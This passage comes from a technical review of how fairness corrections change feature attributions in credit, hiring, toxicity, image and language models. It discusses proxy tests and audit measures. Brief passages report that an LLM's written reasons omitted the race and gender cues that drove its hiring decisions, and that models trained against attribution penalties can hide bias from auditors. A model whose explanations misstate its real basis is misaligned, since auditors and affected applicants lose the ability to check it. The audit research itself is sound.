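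A simpler possible explanation for the spreading is that exponentiated gradient reduction picks at random among several models. If three models each rely on a different input, and the method picks each a third of the time, the mixture's attributions cover three inputs although no model uses more than one. Averaging several uncorrected models could have the same effect. Comparing the corrected model with such an average would show how much of the spreading comes from the fairness constraint, and the same check would help with Anderson and Visweswaran's results.

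The evidence from one applicant per setting is also limited. The researchers presented it as diagrams without numbers, though they report that the patterns held in most cases. Because they set the rates of house and car ownership in each group, they could have tested whether influence moved toward inputs with a known link to group membership, but their discussion of the attributions doesn't address this.

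### Matched borrowers with different attributions

In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) studied credit and income models by matching each person with someone of the other sex or race who had the same true outcome and similar financial inputs, such as income and debt. They computed both people's attributions with integrated gradients, scaled each list of attributions to length 1, and halved the distance between the two lists. The result is 0 if the attributions are proportional and 1 if they are exactly opposite. They call it hidden bias when a pair gets the same decision but clearly different attributions.

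The table gives the average distance and the share of people with hidden bias. Each figure is an average over five splits of the data.

| Correction | German Credit: distance | German Credit: hidden bias | Adult: distance | Adult: hidden bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 68% | 0.48 | 68% |
| Altering inputs to weaken their link with sex | 0.54 | 91% | 0.58 | 91% |
| Adjusting decisions by group after training | 0.55 | 92% | 0.60 | 92% |
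| Exponentiated gradient reduction | 0.54 | 90% | 0.60 | 93% |
| Lagrangian constraint | 0.56 | 68% | 0.48 | 67% |
| Adversary | 0.56 | 71% | 0.49 | 67% |
| Popoola and Sheppard's method | 0.21 | 17% | 0.08 | 1% |

Hidden bias appeared much more common after three standard corrections, but on German Credit the distance between attributions did not increase. The corrections gave more pairs the same decision, which moved them into the hidden-bias category. In the uncorrected model, roughly 93% of people already had different attributions from their match, including about 24% who also received a different decision.

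On Adult, the distance grew, but the rise from 0.48 to 0.60 for group-based adjustments probably reflects a switch from explaining a score to explaining a decision, because such adjustments can't change the score's attributions. The similar rise for exponentiated gradient reduction may have the same cause. Two of the three corrections also didn't work as intended on Adult. Altering the inputs raised the equalized odds gap from 0.12 to 0.30, and adjusting the decisions raised it to 0.35.

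Attributions can also differ between matched people when a model applies one formula to everybody. Suppose two applicants scored by the linear credit model both earn $52,000, but one lives in the west and the other in the east. With the same population averages as before, their attributions are (+4, +15) and (+4, −15). The distance between these attributions is 0.97, almost the maximum.

Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that even a model that treats the groups identically will show some distance, because matched people's inputs differ. They deliberately leave likely proxies such as postcode out of the matching, so in a group-blind model the measure partly detects reliance on those inputs. Detecting this reliance is useful to an auditor, but it is not the same as detecting that the model judges men and women by different standards.

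Their own method adds the distance to the training objective as a penalty. It sharply reduced the distance and cut the equalized odds gap from 0.21 to 0.02 on German Credit and from 0.12 to 0.06 on Adult. On mortgage applications from 2024, where the protected attribute was race, the improvement in distance was smaller, with 0.26 for their method and between 0.36 and 0.40 for the other models. A model is expected to do well on a measure it was trained to minimize, so an independent test of its reliance on proxies would be more convincing.

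Other work on credit and hiring covers only part of a before-and-after comparison. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari, 2026) reports that models of credit card default in Taiwan passed the usual parity tests even though the other inputs could predict gender with an AUC of up to 0.65. This shows that the data contain proxies for gender, but not that a correction made the models rely on them. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2022) identifies the inputs responsible for a disparity and uses them to improve the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, so an auditor of such a correction would know in advance which attributions to check.

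*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* attributes a deployed system's scores to suspected proxies but does not compute attributions for a corrected system. Its baseline for each proxy is the advantaged group's value instead of the population mean. With that baseline, the attributions in the linear credit score would be −30 for eastern applicants and 0 for western applicants, instead of −15 and +15.

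### Gender-related inputs in Alzheimer's diagnosis

A recent health study shows why auditors should write down their expectations in advance. In *Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, Neufang, Akhrif and Beyan (2026) trained models to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from milder cognitive impairment in 757 people. They predicted that correcting for sex bias would shift the models' reliance from demographic proxies toward clinical features. After the correction, more gender-related inputs were important, including caregiving and retirement status, and the researchers welcomed this as a more balanced picture of the disease. But they also write in the introduction that some of the methods aim to increase the influence of gender-related features, so a shift in either direction would have matched one of their expectations.

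The correction alters the inputs to weaken their association with sex, then trains a logistic regression on the altered data. A higher weight on caregiving may therefore be harmless if the altered caregiving variable no longer reveals much about sex. To find out, an auditor would have to test how well the altered inputs predict sex.

Neufang and colleagues compared attributions for only eight people, three women and five men, whom the baseline had misdiagnosed and the corrected model got right. They used LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to slightly altered copies of that person's record. Choosing people whose diagnosis changed makes it likely that their attributions changed too, whether or not other people's did. The baseline also had almost no disparity to correct, since women's rate of positive predictions was 0.997 times men's.

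They also trained a model with an adversary, choosing the best of 100 random seeds. According to its feature attributions, this model relied mainly on cognitive test scores, daily functioning, age and brain volume, and sex was not among its strongest inputs. But they computed attributions only for the corrected model, so these don't show whether the adversary reduced reliance on sex or its proxies.

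### Where the results agree

The studies differ in what they can detect:

| Study | Repeated training | What it compared | Inputs associated with the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grabowicz and colleagues | 10 to 30 trials | Average size of influence | Tracked the two most correlated |
| Anderson and Visweswaran | No | Rank | Not examined |
| *Simulating Biases* | One applicant explained per setting | Single and paired contributions | Known, but not tracked |
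| Popoola and Sheppard | Five data splits | Distance between matched people | Separated from financial inputs |
| Neufang and colleagues | No | Contributions for eight people | Marked as gender-related |

All of these studies found that attributions can change when a disparity shrinks. The evidence that influence moves to proxies is much narrower. It is strongest for group-blind models under a fairness constraint, where Grabowicz and colleagues' simulations agree with the mathematics. Begley and colleagues' results on the Adult dataset are also consistent with a shift to proxies, since the "relationship" feature helped offset the effect of other inputs after an adversarial correction.

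Corrections that can use group membership directly have less need for proxies. In the simulations, reweighing and calibrated equalized odds left the influence of the other inputs roughly unchanged. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues found no large offsetting shares after adjusting decisions by sex, although their method may partly explain this result.

The results for logistic regression on COMPAS seem to conflict. Grabowicz and colleagues found that exponentiated gradient reduction changed the influence of inputs associated with race and significantly lowered accuracy. Anderson and Visweswaran used the same method and found a rank correlation of 0.95, with accuracy falling only from 0.75 to 0.74. The deletion of records probably accounts for part of the difference, since it increased the disparity that the correction had to remove. The rest may come from the studies' different measures, because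 an input can lose much of its influence without changing rank.

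## Before-and-after results on text and images

A credit dataset has a column for postcode, so an auditor can average postcode's attributions over all applicants and compare the averages between two models. Comments and photographs have no such columns, because the word "Muslim" may appear in one comment and not in the next, and the same pixel may show a necktie in one photograph and a wall in another. The auditor therefore has to define the feature first, either as a list of words that refer to a group or as a region of the image where the protected attribute or its proxy appears.

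The audit then can't detect influence from anything outside that list or region. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that hate-speech detectors are biased against African American English, a dialect a person can write in without naming any group.

### Scoring identity words

Wang and colleagues tested whether attributions can help make hate-speech detection fairer. Their models classified online comments from two datasets, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, as toxic or non-toxic. They listed words that refer to race (Black or white), gender (female or male) and religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). They excluded comments with slurs, because a slur is reasonable evidence of toxicity.

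Each comment's score is the attribution of its most influential identity word:

$$\text{score}(x)=a_{j^*},\qquad j^*=\arg\max_{j\in I}|a_j|$$

Here $I$ is the set of identity words in the comment and $a_j$ is the attribution of word $j$. If a comment has two identity words with attributions of 0.05 and −0.30, its score is −0.30. Wang and colleagues call this score sensitive token reliance. A token is a word or part of a word.

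They compared it with a direct test they call individual unfairness, which is the change in the predicted probability when another group's words replace the identity words. Suppose a model gives a comment about Muslims a 70% probability of being toxic, but 40% with Christian words instead and 60% with Jewish words. The last two average 50%, so the individual unfairness is 20 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, for the task and prompted three newer ones from the Llama and Qwen families. They applied six fairness corrections to the trained models, including balancing the groups in the training data and adding copies of comments with the identity words swapped. They tried three prompt changes on the newer models, including an instruction not to rely on stereotypes.

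No correction improved every measure. Adding swapped copies cut BERT's average individual unfairness for race from 3.2 to 0.5 points. But the gap in false negative rates between comments about Black and white people rose from 10 to 18 points, and the gap in false positive rates rose from 0.5 to 5.9.

### Detecting biased predictions

Wang and colleagues first tested whether the identity-word score reveals which predictions are biased. They compared 16 variants of attribution methods. For each one, they calculated the correlation between the score and individual unfairness, separately for each group and predicted class, and averaged the absolute values. The table gives results for race on Civil Comments. Its last column comes from a smaller test with human annotators.

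| Attribution method | BERT | Qwen3-4B | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, unsigned | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Occlusion, signed | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Gradient times input, unsigned | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gradient times input, signed | 0.30 | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

Occlusion hides a word and measures how much the output changes. Attention is the weight that the model's layers give to each word. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, so gradient methods produce many numbers per word. The signed version averages these, so positive and negative numbers can cancel, while the unsigned version measures their overall size.

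KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did badly on both models, though this may be due more to poor estimates than to Shapley values themselves. On BERT it took 0.14 seconds per comment, while occlusion, which normally runs the model once per token, took 0.33. KernelSHAP therefore probably ran the model on fewer altered versions of a comment than the comment had tokens, which is far too few for a stable estimate.

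A correlation of 0.66 is high enough to help an auditor choose which comments to review. The best correlation for Qwen3-4B, 0.32, accounts for only about 10% of the variation in unfairness. The comparison also favors occlusion, since hiding a word and swapping it are similar operations. An auditor who already has the word lists could run the swap test directly, with only one or two extra model runs per comment. Attributions are more useful for words that have no natural counterpart in another group.

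The scores still detected biased predictions in corrected models that remained unfair, such as BERT trained on balanced groups. Correlations were lower after corrections that removed most of the individual unfairness, because little was left to detect.

Asking a language model whether a prediction was biased worked less well than using gradient scores. Qwen3-4B flagged 86 of its own 4,000 predictions, and these were less unfair on average than the rest (0.07 points compared with 2.59). The larger GPT-OSS-120B flagged 399, which averaged 4.42 points compared with 2.35 for the rest. Flagging the half of the predictions with the largest unsigned gradient scores gave averages of 5.02 for the flagged half and 0.09 for the other.

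Six human annotators read 48 comments and judged whether each was toxic. After judging each comment, they saw either three signed or three unsigned explanations of the model's prediction. For each explanation, they rated from 1 to 5 how much the prediction seemed to depend on racial bias. The table shows how well these ratings correlated with individual unfairness.

If we treat the 48 comments as independent, the 95% interval for the best correlation, 0.43, runs from about 0.17 to 0.64, so the order of the methods is uncertain. The annotators found the unsigned gradient explanations easiest to interpret, but their ratings using these explanations were nearly uninformative. Their ratings using attention, which they found hardest to interpret, had a correlation of 0.40. The test had no condition without explanations, so we can't tell how well people would have done with only the comment and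 the prediction.

### Choosing the fairest model

The second question is closer to a before-and-after audit because it involves comparing models. Wang and colleagues ranked the baseline and corrected versions of each model by their average absolute identity-word score on 200 to 500 comments. They checked this ranking against the versions' individual unfairness on separate test comments. For comparison, they also ranked the versions by individual unfairness on the same 200 to 500 comments.

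No attribution method consistently matched measuring unfairness directly. For the prompted models, direct measurement ranked all four versions correctly. Wang and colleagues suggest that corrections change how a model's attributions behave, which makes comparisons between models less reliable than comparisons within a single model.

An invented example shows one way this can happen. A baseline model adds 10 percentage points to the probability of "toxic" when a comment mentions Black people and nothing when it mentions white people. If equal numbers of comments mention each group, the average occlusion score is 5 points and the individual unfairness is 10. The corrected model adds 10 points for either group, which doubles the average score to 10 points and reduces the unfairness to zero.

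Averaging the signed scores by group would avoid this mistake. The averages go from 10 and 0 to 10 and 10, so an auditor would see that the correction closed the gap by treating mentions of white people as more toxic. Wang and colleagues tested whether group differences in the absolute score predicted gaps in accuracy and error rates, and found that they did no better than chance. But the same gaps measured on the validation comments did no better either, so the test is weak evidence about attributions in particular.

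### Penalizing attributions in training

For the third question, they added the identity-word attributions to the quantity that training minimizes:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha L_{\text{debias}}$$

$L_{\text{debias}}$ is the average size of the attributions on identity words, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Wang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ to balance accuracy against fairness. The penalty consistently reduced gaps in false negative rates, usually with little loss of accuracy. In one case, penalizing integrated gradients in BERT cut the racial gap in false negative rates from 8.9 to 2.1 points while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. However, the gaps in accuracy and false positive rates grew.

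A model trained this way might keep its bias and merely have smaller attributions, as Dimanov and colleagues warned. To check for this, Wang and colleagues repeated the detection test on the penalized models. Occlusion and most unsigned gradient methods still detected biased predictions about as well as before. Attention became much less informative, especially when the training penalized attention. An auditor should therefore use a method that the developer did not train against.

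The penalty could also shift influence onto unlisted words. In one test, Wang and colleagues used only five pronouns as the identity words for gender, but measured unfairness with the full lists of 222 words per gender. The penalty worked about as well as before, so the bias had not simply moved from pronouns to other gendered words. The test can't rule out a shift to dialect or topic, because swapping listed words doesn't change either.

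### Regions of a photograph

The usual attribution for images is a saliency map, which scores each pixel by its relevance to the output. In *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps* (2025), Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues trained a network to recognize smiles in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. The protected attribute was wearing a necktie in one experiment and wearing a hat in a second. They left out some photographs to set the correlation between the attribute and smiling at levels from 0 to 0.8. The test photographs had no such correlation.

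They drew a rectangle around the area where a necktie usually appears and compared the maps before and after each correction with four measures:

- The share of the image's total relevance that lies inside the rectangle.
- The average drop in relevance per pixel inside it.
- The share of its pixels whose relevance dropped.
- Whether the drop was statistically significant at the 1% level.

Adjusting the decision threshold left the maps unchanged, as expected. Two adversarial methods reduced relevance in the necktie area. Two ClArC methods produced the largest visible reductions. They find the direction inside the network that corresponds to the necktie and suppress its influence. One of them removed almost all relevance from the area in three of the four combinations of necktie and smile. The ClArC methods also reduced the equalized odds gap, although they do not optimize for fairness.

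Sztukiewicz and colleagues conclude that improvements in fairness accompany shifts in the maps and vice versa, but their results support a weaker connection. They did not calculate a correlation between the two, and an adversarial method had the smallest equalized odds gap, although the ClArC methods changed the maps most. A threshold adjustment can also narrow a gap without changing the maps.

The second measure can also be misleading when relevance values are negative. For smiling people in neckties, the baseline's maps had strongly negative relevance in the necktie area. If a correction raises the average there from −0.3 to 0, the necktie no longer has any influence, but the measure is −0.3, which counts as an increase in relevance. Using absolute values would avoid this.

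An attribution map can show which pixels affected the output, but not which property of those pixels mattered. After the ClArC corrections, relevance moved from the necktie to the face. The area around the mouth shows a smile, but it can also show lipstick or a beard. If the protected attribute were sex, a network could switch from relying on neckties to relying on beards, and the map would show the same shift toward the face, which would look like an improvement.

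Sztukiewicz and colleagues limit their measures to features that fit inside a rectangle, which leaves out sex, age and skin color. They point out that the necktie is a proxy for being male. But they measured the gap between people with and without neckties, so the results don't show whether the corrected networks treated men and women more equally. Lohaus and colleagues found that networks with more equal results can encode gender more sharply, which is a reason not to assume that the corrected networks did.

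Some corrections also include the maps in the training objective, as *Attention IoU* (2025) describes. Maps from models corrected this way need an independent check, for the same reason that attention did in the hate-speech study.

### Language models in hiring and lending

A full audit of a corrected language model that screens applicants would show which words in an application gained or lost influence. Recent studies come close, but most either compare decisions before and after a correction or examine the inside of a single model.

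In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview candidates, using real résumés with names that signaled race and gender. Instructions to avoid bias worked in simple tests. But when the prompt also described the company, or told the model to be highly selective, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favoring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

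Their correction changes the model's internal state. They averaged this state over inputs associated with each group, found the direction $u$ that separates the two averages, and moved every résumé to the midpoint $b$ along it:

$$v'=v-\bigl(\langle v,u\rangle-b\bigr)\,u$$

If the averages for Black and white candidates are 1 and 3 on this scale, every résumé gets a 2. This resembles the averaging that Grabowicz and colleagues recommend. In the open models that Karvonen and Marks corrected, the gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1.

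Karvonen and Marks also tested college as a proxy for race, using résumés without names that listed membership in an alumni group from either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models favored candidates from the Black colleges, and the correction reduced this gap too, although it came from a separate dataset that wasn't designed with these colleges in mind. This is good evidence that the models had used college as a proxy for race. But they compared interview rates, not attributions, so we don't know whether other details in the résumés gained influence. An auditor could find out by hiding one line of each résumé at a time and running the models with and without the correction.

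A model's written reasons can't replace that test. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which changing the demographic signal reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and the model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Asking for reasons doesn't reliably reduce bias either. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models and found that asking for reasons reduced bias in some and increased it in others.

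*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* measured how strongly each word in a loan application matched a model's internal direction for race. The scores peaked sharply at the name of the applicant's university and barely rose at other words. A correction that pushed against this direction cut racial gaps in interest rates by about a third on average. The main text reports word scores only for the uncorrected model, so it doesn't show whether the correction reduced the peak at the university's name. In one test where the university was the only sign of race, the average gap fell from 0.29 to 0.16 percentage points, but the number of applicants with any gap rose from 58 to 72 out of 197.

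Internal features can also change meaning from one prompt to another. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) describes a search for the part of a model's internal state that has the same effect on decisions as the race suggested by an applicant's name. Averaging this part over applicants reduced bias in Google's small Gemma model by 37% to 57%, but the correction could fail when the prompt's format changed. This part also took up 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions, so it may well carry information besides race. An auditor who finds a direction for race in the baseline would have to check that it still represents race in the corrected model.

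*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) comes closest to a before-and-after result on internal proxies. It identified the 100 internal features that contributed most to a model's stereotyped predictions about professions. These features responded to formal, technical and academic language rather than to explicit mentions of a group. Switching them off reduced the stereotyping without impairing the model's ability to recognize names. However, when the task was to predict education, the same kind of intervention made the model choose a bachelor's degree for nearly every profession.

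Other work examines models whose decisions already look fair. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave a Gemma model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white applicants. The model approved 27.1% of the applications with Black-associated names and 27.3% of those with white-associated names. They then calculated the average difference in the model's internal activations between the two versions, multiplied it by up to 40, and added it to the activations for applications with white-associated names. In the middle layers, adding 40 times the difference reversed almost all the approvals. Adding differences between names from the same racial group had much less effect.

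The experiment shows that the model contains information about race that can affect its decisions. It doesn't show that this information affects them at its normal strength, and the nearly equal approval rates suggest that it doesn't. Tripathy and Buckmann also used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to look for individual internal features that represent race, and found none. An audit that compared only individual features could therefore miss the information about race.

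They attribute the equal approval rates to instruction tuning, the later training stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful outputs. The same model before that stage, which would be the obvious baseline, has no pattern of decisions to compare because it approved every application.

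## Confirming a suspected proxy, and what attributions cannot certify

Suppose the lender retrains both models 25 times and finds that the correction reliably raises postcode's attribution. That is a reason to investigate postcode, but it doesn't show that the model discriminates by proxy. As Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, an input that could serve as a proxy may not affect a model's predictions, and even if it does, the protected group may not be worse off. The attribution shows only that the model uses postcode. The auditor still has to find out how much postcode reveals about race, which decisions it changes, and whether other inputs would take its place if the lender removed it.

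### How much the input reveals

In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Nirek Sharma of the lender Upstart shows that the obvious test for a proxy, measuring its correlation with group membership across all applicants, can miss an input that reveals group membership for only a few people. One simulated input had a value that only 1% of people shared. The protected group was 20% of the population but about 92% of the people with that value. Yet the input's correlation with group membership was only 0.19, and its AUC for predicting the group was 0.51, barely above chance. A flexible model could still use that value to treat those people differently.

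Sharma's test instead looks for the range of values with the highest share of group members, and calls the input a proxy if that share reaches a threshold $T$. A fixed threshold would be much harder to reach for small groups, so $T$ depends on the group's share of the population, $\pi$, and on the strength of evidence required, $B$:

$$T=\frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}$$

Here $B$ is how many times as common the value must be among group members as among everyone else.

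| Group's share of the population | Threshold for $B=3$ | Threshold for $B=19$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 20% | 43% | 83% |
| 3% | 8% | 37% |

In the segregated town, an eastern address is four times as common in group B as in group A, and 80% of eastern applicants belong to group B. Postcode therefore counts as a proxy when $B=3$ but not when $B=19$. Sharma uses 19 in simulations and 3 on census data. He leaves the choice to the lender and suggests using inputs that people already accept, such as credit scores, as a guide. This is a weakness in an audit because a lender could clear almost any input by raising $B$. It would be safer to fix $B$ in the written expectation. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

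On the Adult data, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for being male and "wife" as a proxy for being female. On Californian census data, it flagged education as a proxy for being in the category "some other race." That category made up 11.7% of the population but at least 29% of people without a high school diploma, just above the threshold of 28% for $B=3$. Few people would consider this a good reason for an income model to ignore education.

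Sharma also proposes a repair, which adds a correction to the suspect input instead of deleting it. The correction is a function $g$ of the other inputs:

$$x_{\text{adjusted}}=x_{\text{proxy}}+g(x_{\text{other}})$$

In simulations, every adjusted input passed the test, and highly predictive inputs usually kept more than two-thirds of their predictive value. But the model also receives the other inputs, so a flexible enough model could compute $g(x_{\text{other}})$, subtract it and recover the original proxy. Sharma acknowledges that inputs that each pass the test can still reveal the group when combined.

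To check whether inputs reveal group membership in combination, the auditor can train a classifier to predict it from all of them. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023) did this on the Adult dataset after removing sex and the inputs correlated with it. The remaining inputs still predicted sex with an AUC of about 0.80. On German Credit, two classifiers reached 0.71 but another reached only 0.51, so one classifier's failure doesn't rule out a proxy. Training the classifier with and without postcode would show how much postcode adds to what the other inputs reveal.

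Lenders often have to estimate race from surnames and addresses, and errors in these estimates make proxies look weaker. In Sharma's example, a group makes up 95% of the people in some range of an input's values, but imperfect estimates put its share at 86%. The auditor can lower the threshold to compensate if the errors are unrelated to the input. This fails for postcode, because the estimate of race already depends on the address.

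### How many decisions it changes

*Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) looked for parts of a model that both revealed a protected attribute and strongly affected decisions. It trained a decision tree on the Adult dataset without gender, found a part that used the relationship input as a proxy for gender, and replaced that part. The tree's output was then less strongly associated with gender.

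A simpler approach is to disable whole inputs. *Using Explainability for Bias Mitigation* (Sogancioglu, Kaya and Salah, 2023) proposes ProxyMute, a method for models that assess job candidates. It uses an explanation method to find proxies for an attribute such as gender, then disables them when the model makes a prediction. The paper proposes this as a correction, but an auditor can use the same step as a test by giving every applicant the same value for the suspected proxy and counting how many decisions change. The count also matters legally. Weerts and colleagues think claimants are most likely to succeed if they can show that the use of a proxy made their outcome worse, for instance by pushing a score across the cutoff.

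Disabling a proxy can narrow or widen the gap between groups, depending on how the model was using it. In the loan model that omits race, disabling postcode closes the remaining gap, because the old discrimination was acting through postcode. In the corrected hiring model, the penalty on the sport was offsetting a gap, so disabling the sport reopens it. Suppose the employer hires everyone with an above-average score and the inputs follow normal distributions within each sex. The corrected model hires 50% of each sex. With the sport disabled, it would hire 72% of men and 28% of women, and about 23% of all decisions would change. This result would confuse an auditor who expected every proxy to harm the protected group.

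### Whether another input takes its place

Disabling an input leaves the rest of the model unchanged, but a lender that deletes postcode would normally retrain the model, which can then rely on another proxy instead. In the earlier example of a loan model with two equally strong proxies, here postcode and shopping habits, each proxy gets a weight of 0.44.

| Model | Weight on postcode | Weight on shopping habits | Gap between groups |
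|---|---|---|---|
| Both proxies | 0.44 | 0.44 | 1.06 points |
| Postcode disabled | 0 | 0.44 | 0.53 points |
| Retrained without postcode | 0 | 0.60 | 0.72 points |

Disabling postcode halves the gap, but after retraining the gap is only about a third smaller than at the start. The 0.19-point difference between the last two rows is the influence that shifted from postcode to shopping habits. In a more extreme case, Begley and colleagues removed a model's dependence on sex and nearly the whole gap remained.

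When retraining a corrected model, the auditor should apply the same correction again. If the employer deletes the sport and still demands equal average scores from a linear model, merit is the only input left, and the model can meet the constraint only by giving everyone the same score. That result would be strong evidence that the correction depended on the proxy. With dozens of inputs, the model would more likely rely on other proxies instead.

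The auditor should repeat this test too, because when two possible substitutes are about equally useful, chance can determine which one gains more influence in a single retrained model.

### Equally fair models, different people

These tests show what a suspected input does, but the lender also needs to know whose decisions the correction changed. In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) propose five measures for this, called FRAME, and apply them to several corrections on five datasets. Where possible, they chose settings that gave the corrections similar accuracy and fairness. The table shows results on the Adult dataset for corrections that aim at demographic parity.

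| Measure | Question | Result on Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Impact size | How many decisions changed? | 9% to 19%, depending on the correction |
| Change direction | Who gained and who lost? | Most corrections mainly turned men's acceptances into rejections |
| Decision rates | How many people does the model now accept? | From about 9% to about 17% |
| Affected subpopulations | What do the people with changed decisions have in common? | Two corrections affected women with different marital statuses and education |
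| Neglected subpopulations | Is the model still unfair within some subgroup? | Large gaps remained among people under 26 |

The differences in decision rates are the most striking:

| Model | Accuracy | Men accepted | Women accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.5% | 27.9% | 8.8% |
| Learned representation | 81.7% | 17.4% | 17.9% |
| Adversary | 83.2% | 14.5% | 14.1% |
| Reject option | 82.3% | 9.3% | 8.8% |

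The learned representation rewrites the training data to hide group membership, and the reject option reverses the baseline's least certain decisions. The two corrected models would score about the same on a fairness test, but one doubled women's acceptance rate, while the other left it unchanged and rejected two-thirds of the men the baseline would have accepted.

Krco and colleagues also counted the people whose decisions every correction changed, as a share of those whose decisions at least one correction changed. This overlap was below 9% on all five datasets and below 2% for the parity corrections on the credit default data. The latter could hardly have exceeded 2%, because the reject option changed 0.4% of decisions on those data and exponentiated gradient reduction changed 18.4%. On Adult, the corrections changed decisions for more similar numbers of people, so the low overlap there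 is better evidence that they affected different people.

The corrected models were only roughly equal in accuracy, and exponentiated gradient reduction was well below the others on Adult, at 77%. Across ten training runs, it changed 18.9% of decisions on average, but only 0.06% of people had their decision changed in every run. This instability comes partly from its random choice of decision rules. Group thresholds changed 8.6% of decisions on average, and 8.5% of people had their decision changed in every run, so whether a person's decision changed depended much less on chance.

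The last measure illustrates how an overall gap can close while gaps within subgroups remain. Under nearly every parity correction, one sex's acceptance rate among people under 26 was less than half the other's. High incomes are rare at that age, which makes the ratio noisy, but a lender with many young applicants would want to investigate the gap.

For the fourth measure, Krco and colleagues suggest applying an explanation method to the set of people whose decisions changed. This fits well with treating the correction as its own model, since the auditor can compute attributions for the corrected decision minus the baseline decision. In their analysis, the features that distinguished the affected people varied from one retraining to the next. A claim such as "this correction mostly affects married women" therefore needs to be checked across repeated training runs, just as a claim about postcode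 does.

### Changes of order within a group

A lender could restore the old acceptance rate by moving the cutoff, but that would not undo changes in applicants' relative order. *Reranking Individuals* (Goethals, Favier and Calders, 2024) compared how neural networks ranked people before and after seven corrections. It used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.78 means that 11% of pairs changed order. The table converts the paper's results this way.

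| Correction | Adult: women | Adult: men | COMPAS: Black defendants | COMPAS: white defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned representation | 50% | 48% | 42% | 23% |
| Altered inputs | 14% | 12% | 6% | 2% |
| Adversary | 11% | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| Meta fair classifier | 18% | 17% | 5% | 3% |
| Three adjustments after training | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A random ranking would produce a reversal rate of 50%, so on Adult the learned representation had discarded nearly all the information the baseline used to distinguish among women. The meta fair classifier, which takes a fairness measure as one of its inputs, reversed 94% of pairs of non-white students on a law school dataset. This looks more like a failure of the method than a correction. The smaller reversal rates are harder to interpret, because a retrained copy of the baseline would also reverse some pairs.

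The zeros are slightly misleading because one of the three adjustments equalizes odds by flipping randomly chosen decisions within each group. The scores keep their order, but someone can be accepted while a person from the same group with a higher score is rejected.

Reordering people can improve a model's ranking. On Adult, the AUC for telling high-earning from low-earning women rose from 0.811 to 0.834 with the adversary. Goethals and colleagues proved that the best fair decisions need only a separate threshold for each group if, within every group, the biased score ranks people in the same order as their true, fair probability of a positive outcome. Otherwise, thresholds alone are not enough, and a correction has a reason to reorder people.

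For example, suppose discrimination lowers every woman's score by 10%. The order among women is still right, so lowering their cutoff by 10% solves the problem. But if an employer's past decisions penalized only women who had taken parental leave, the order among women is wrong. An auditor who finds reordering should therefore ask the developer what bias within the group the change was meant to remove.

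The theorem assumes that bias is the score's only source of error, which is never quite true. It also does little to help a lender that isn't allowed to use race, since a group-blind model generally can't reach parity without changing people's ranking.

The same corrections produced different results in the two studies. On the Adult dataset, the reject option accepted about 9% of people in the experiments by Krco and colleagues and 39.3% in those by Goethals and colleagues. The learned representation accepted about 17% and 0.5%, respectively. Krco and colleagues tuned their settings, while Goethals and colleagues mostly used defaults. A correction's name is evidently a poor guide to whom it will affect, so each deployed version needs its own check.

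### A hiring audit, one decision at a time

Jay Barach's *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* checks each decision separately. It sorts the inputs into merit (on the Adult dataset, education, weekly hours and type of employer) and protected proxies (sex, race and being over 40). The audit then scores each person twice, once as recorded and once with the protected inputs set to common values meant to represent the advantaged group. The difference between the scores is the shift, and the audit flags a decision if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cutoff.

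On Adult, the audit flagged 8.0% of decisions and found that 0.90% of all decisions were rejections that would have been acceptances. On COMPAS, with race as the only protected input, these figures were 2.7% and 2.65%.

The Adult figures imply that treating everyone as a member of the advantaged group would have changed about 7.1% of decisions from acceptances to rejections. That is odd, because this treatment should not make so many people worse off. The likely reason is that the audit classes people over 40 as disadvantaged, although in these data they are more likely than younger people to have high incomes. Resetting their age therefore lowers their scores.

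This also changes how we should interpret the improvement that Barach obtained by reversing every flagged decision. The sexes' acceptance rates moved closer together mostly because more men were rejected. We can calculate from the published rates that men's acceptance rate fell from about 18% to 8%, while women's rose only from about 1.4% to 3.6%.

An earlier version of the audit had measured bias by attribution size alone, as the protected inputs' share of a person's total absolute attribution. As a way to find the flagged decisions, this did worse than guessing:

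| Signal | AUC for finding changed decisions on Adult |
|---|---|
| Size of the shift in score | 0.963 |
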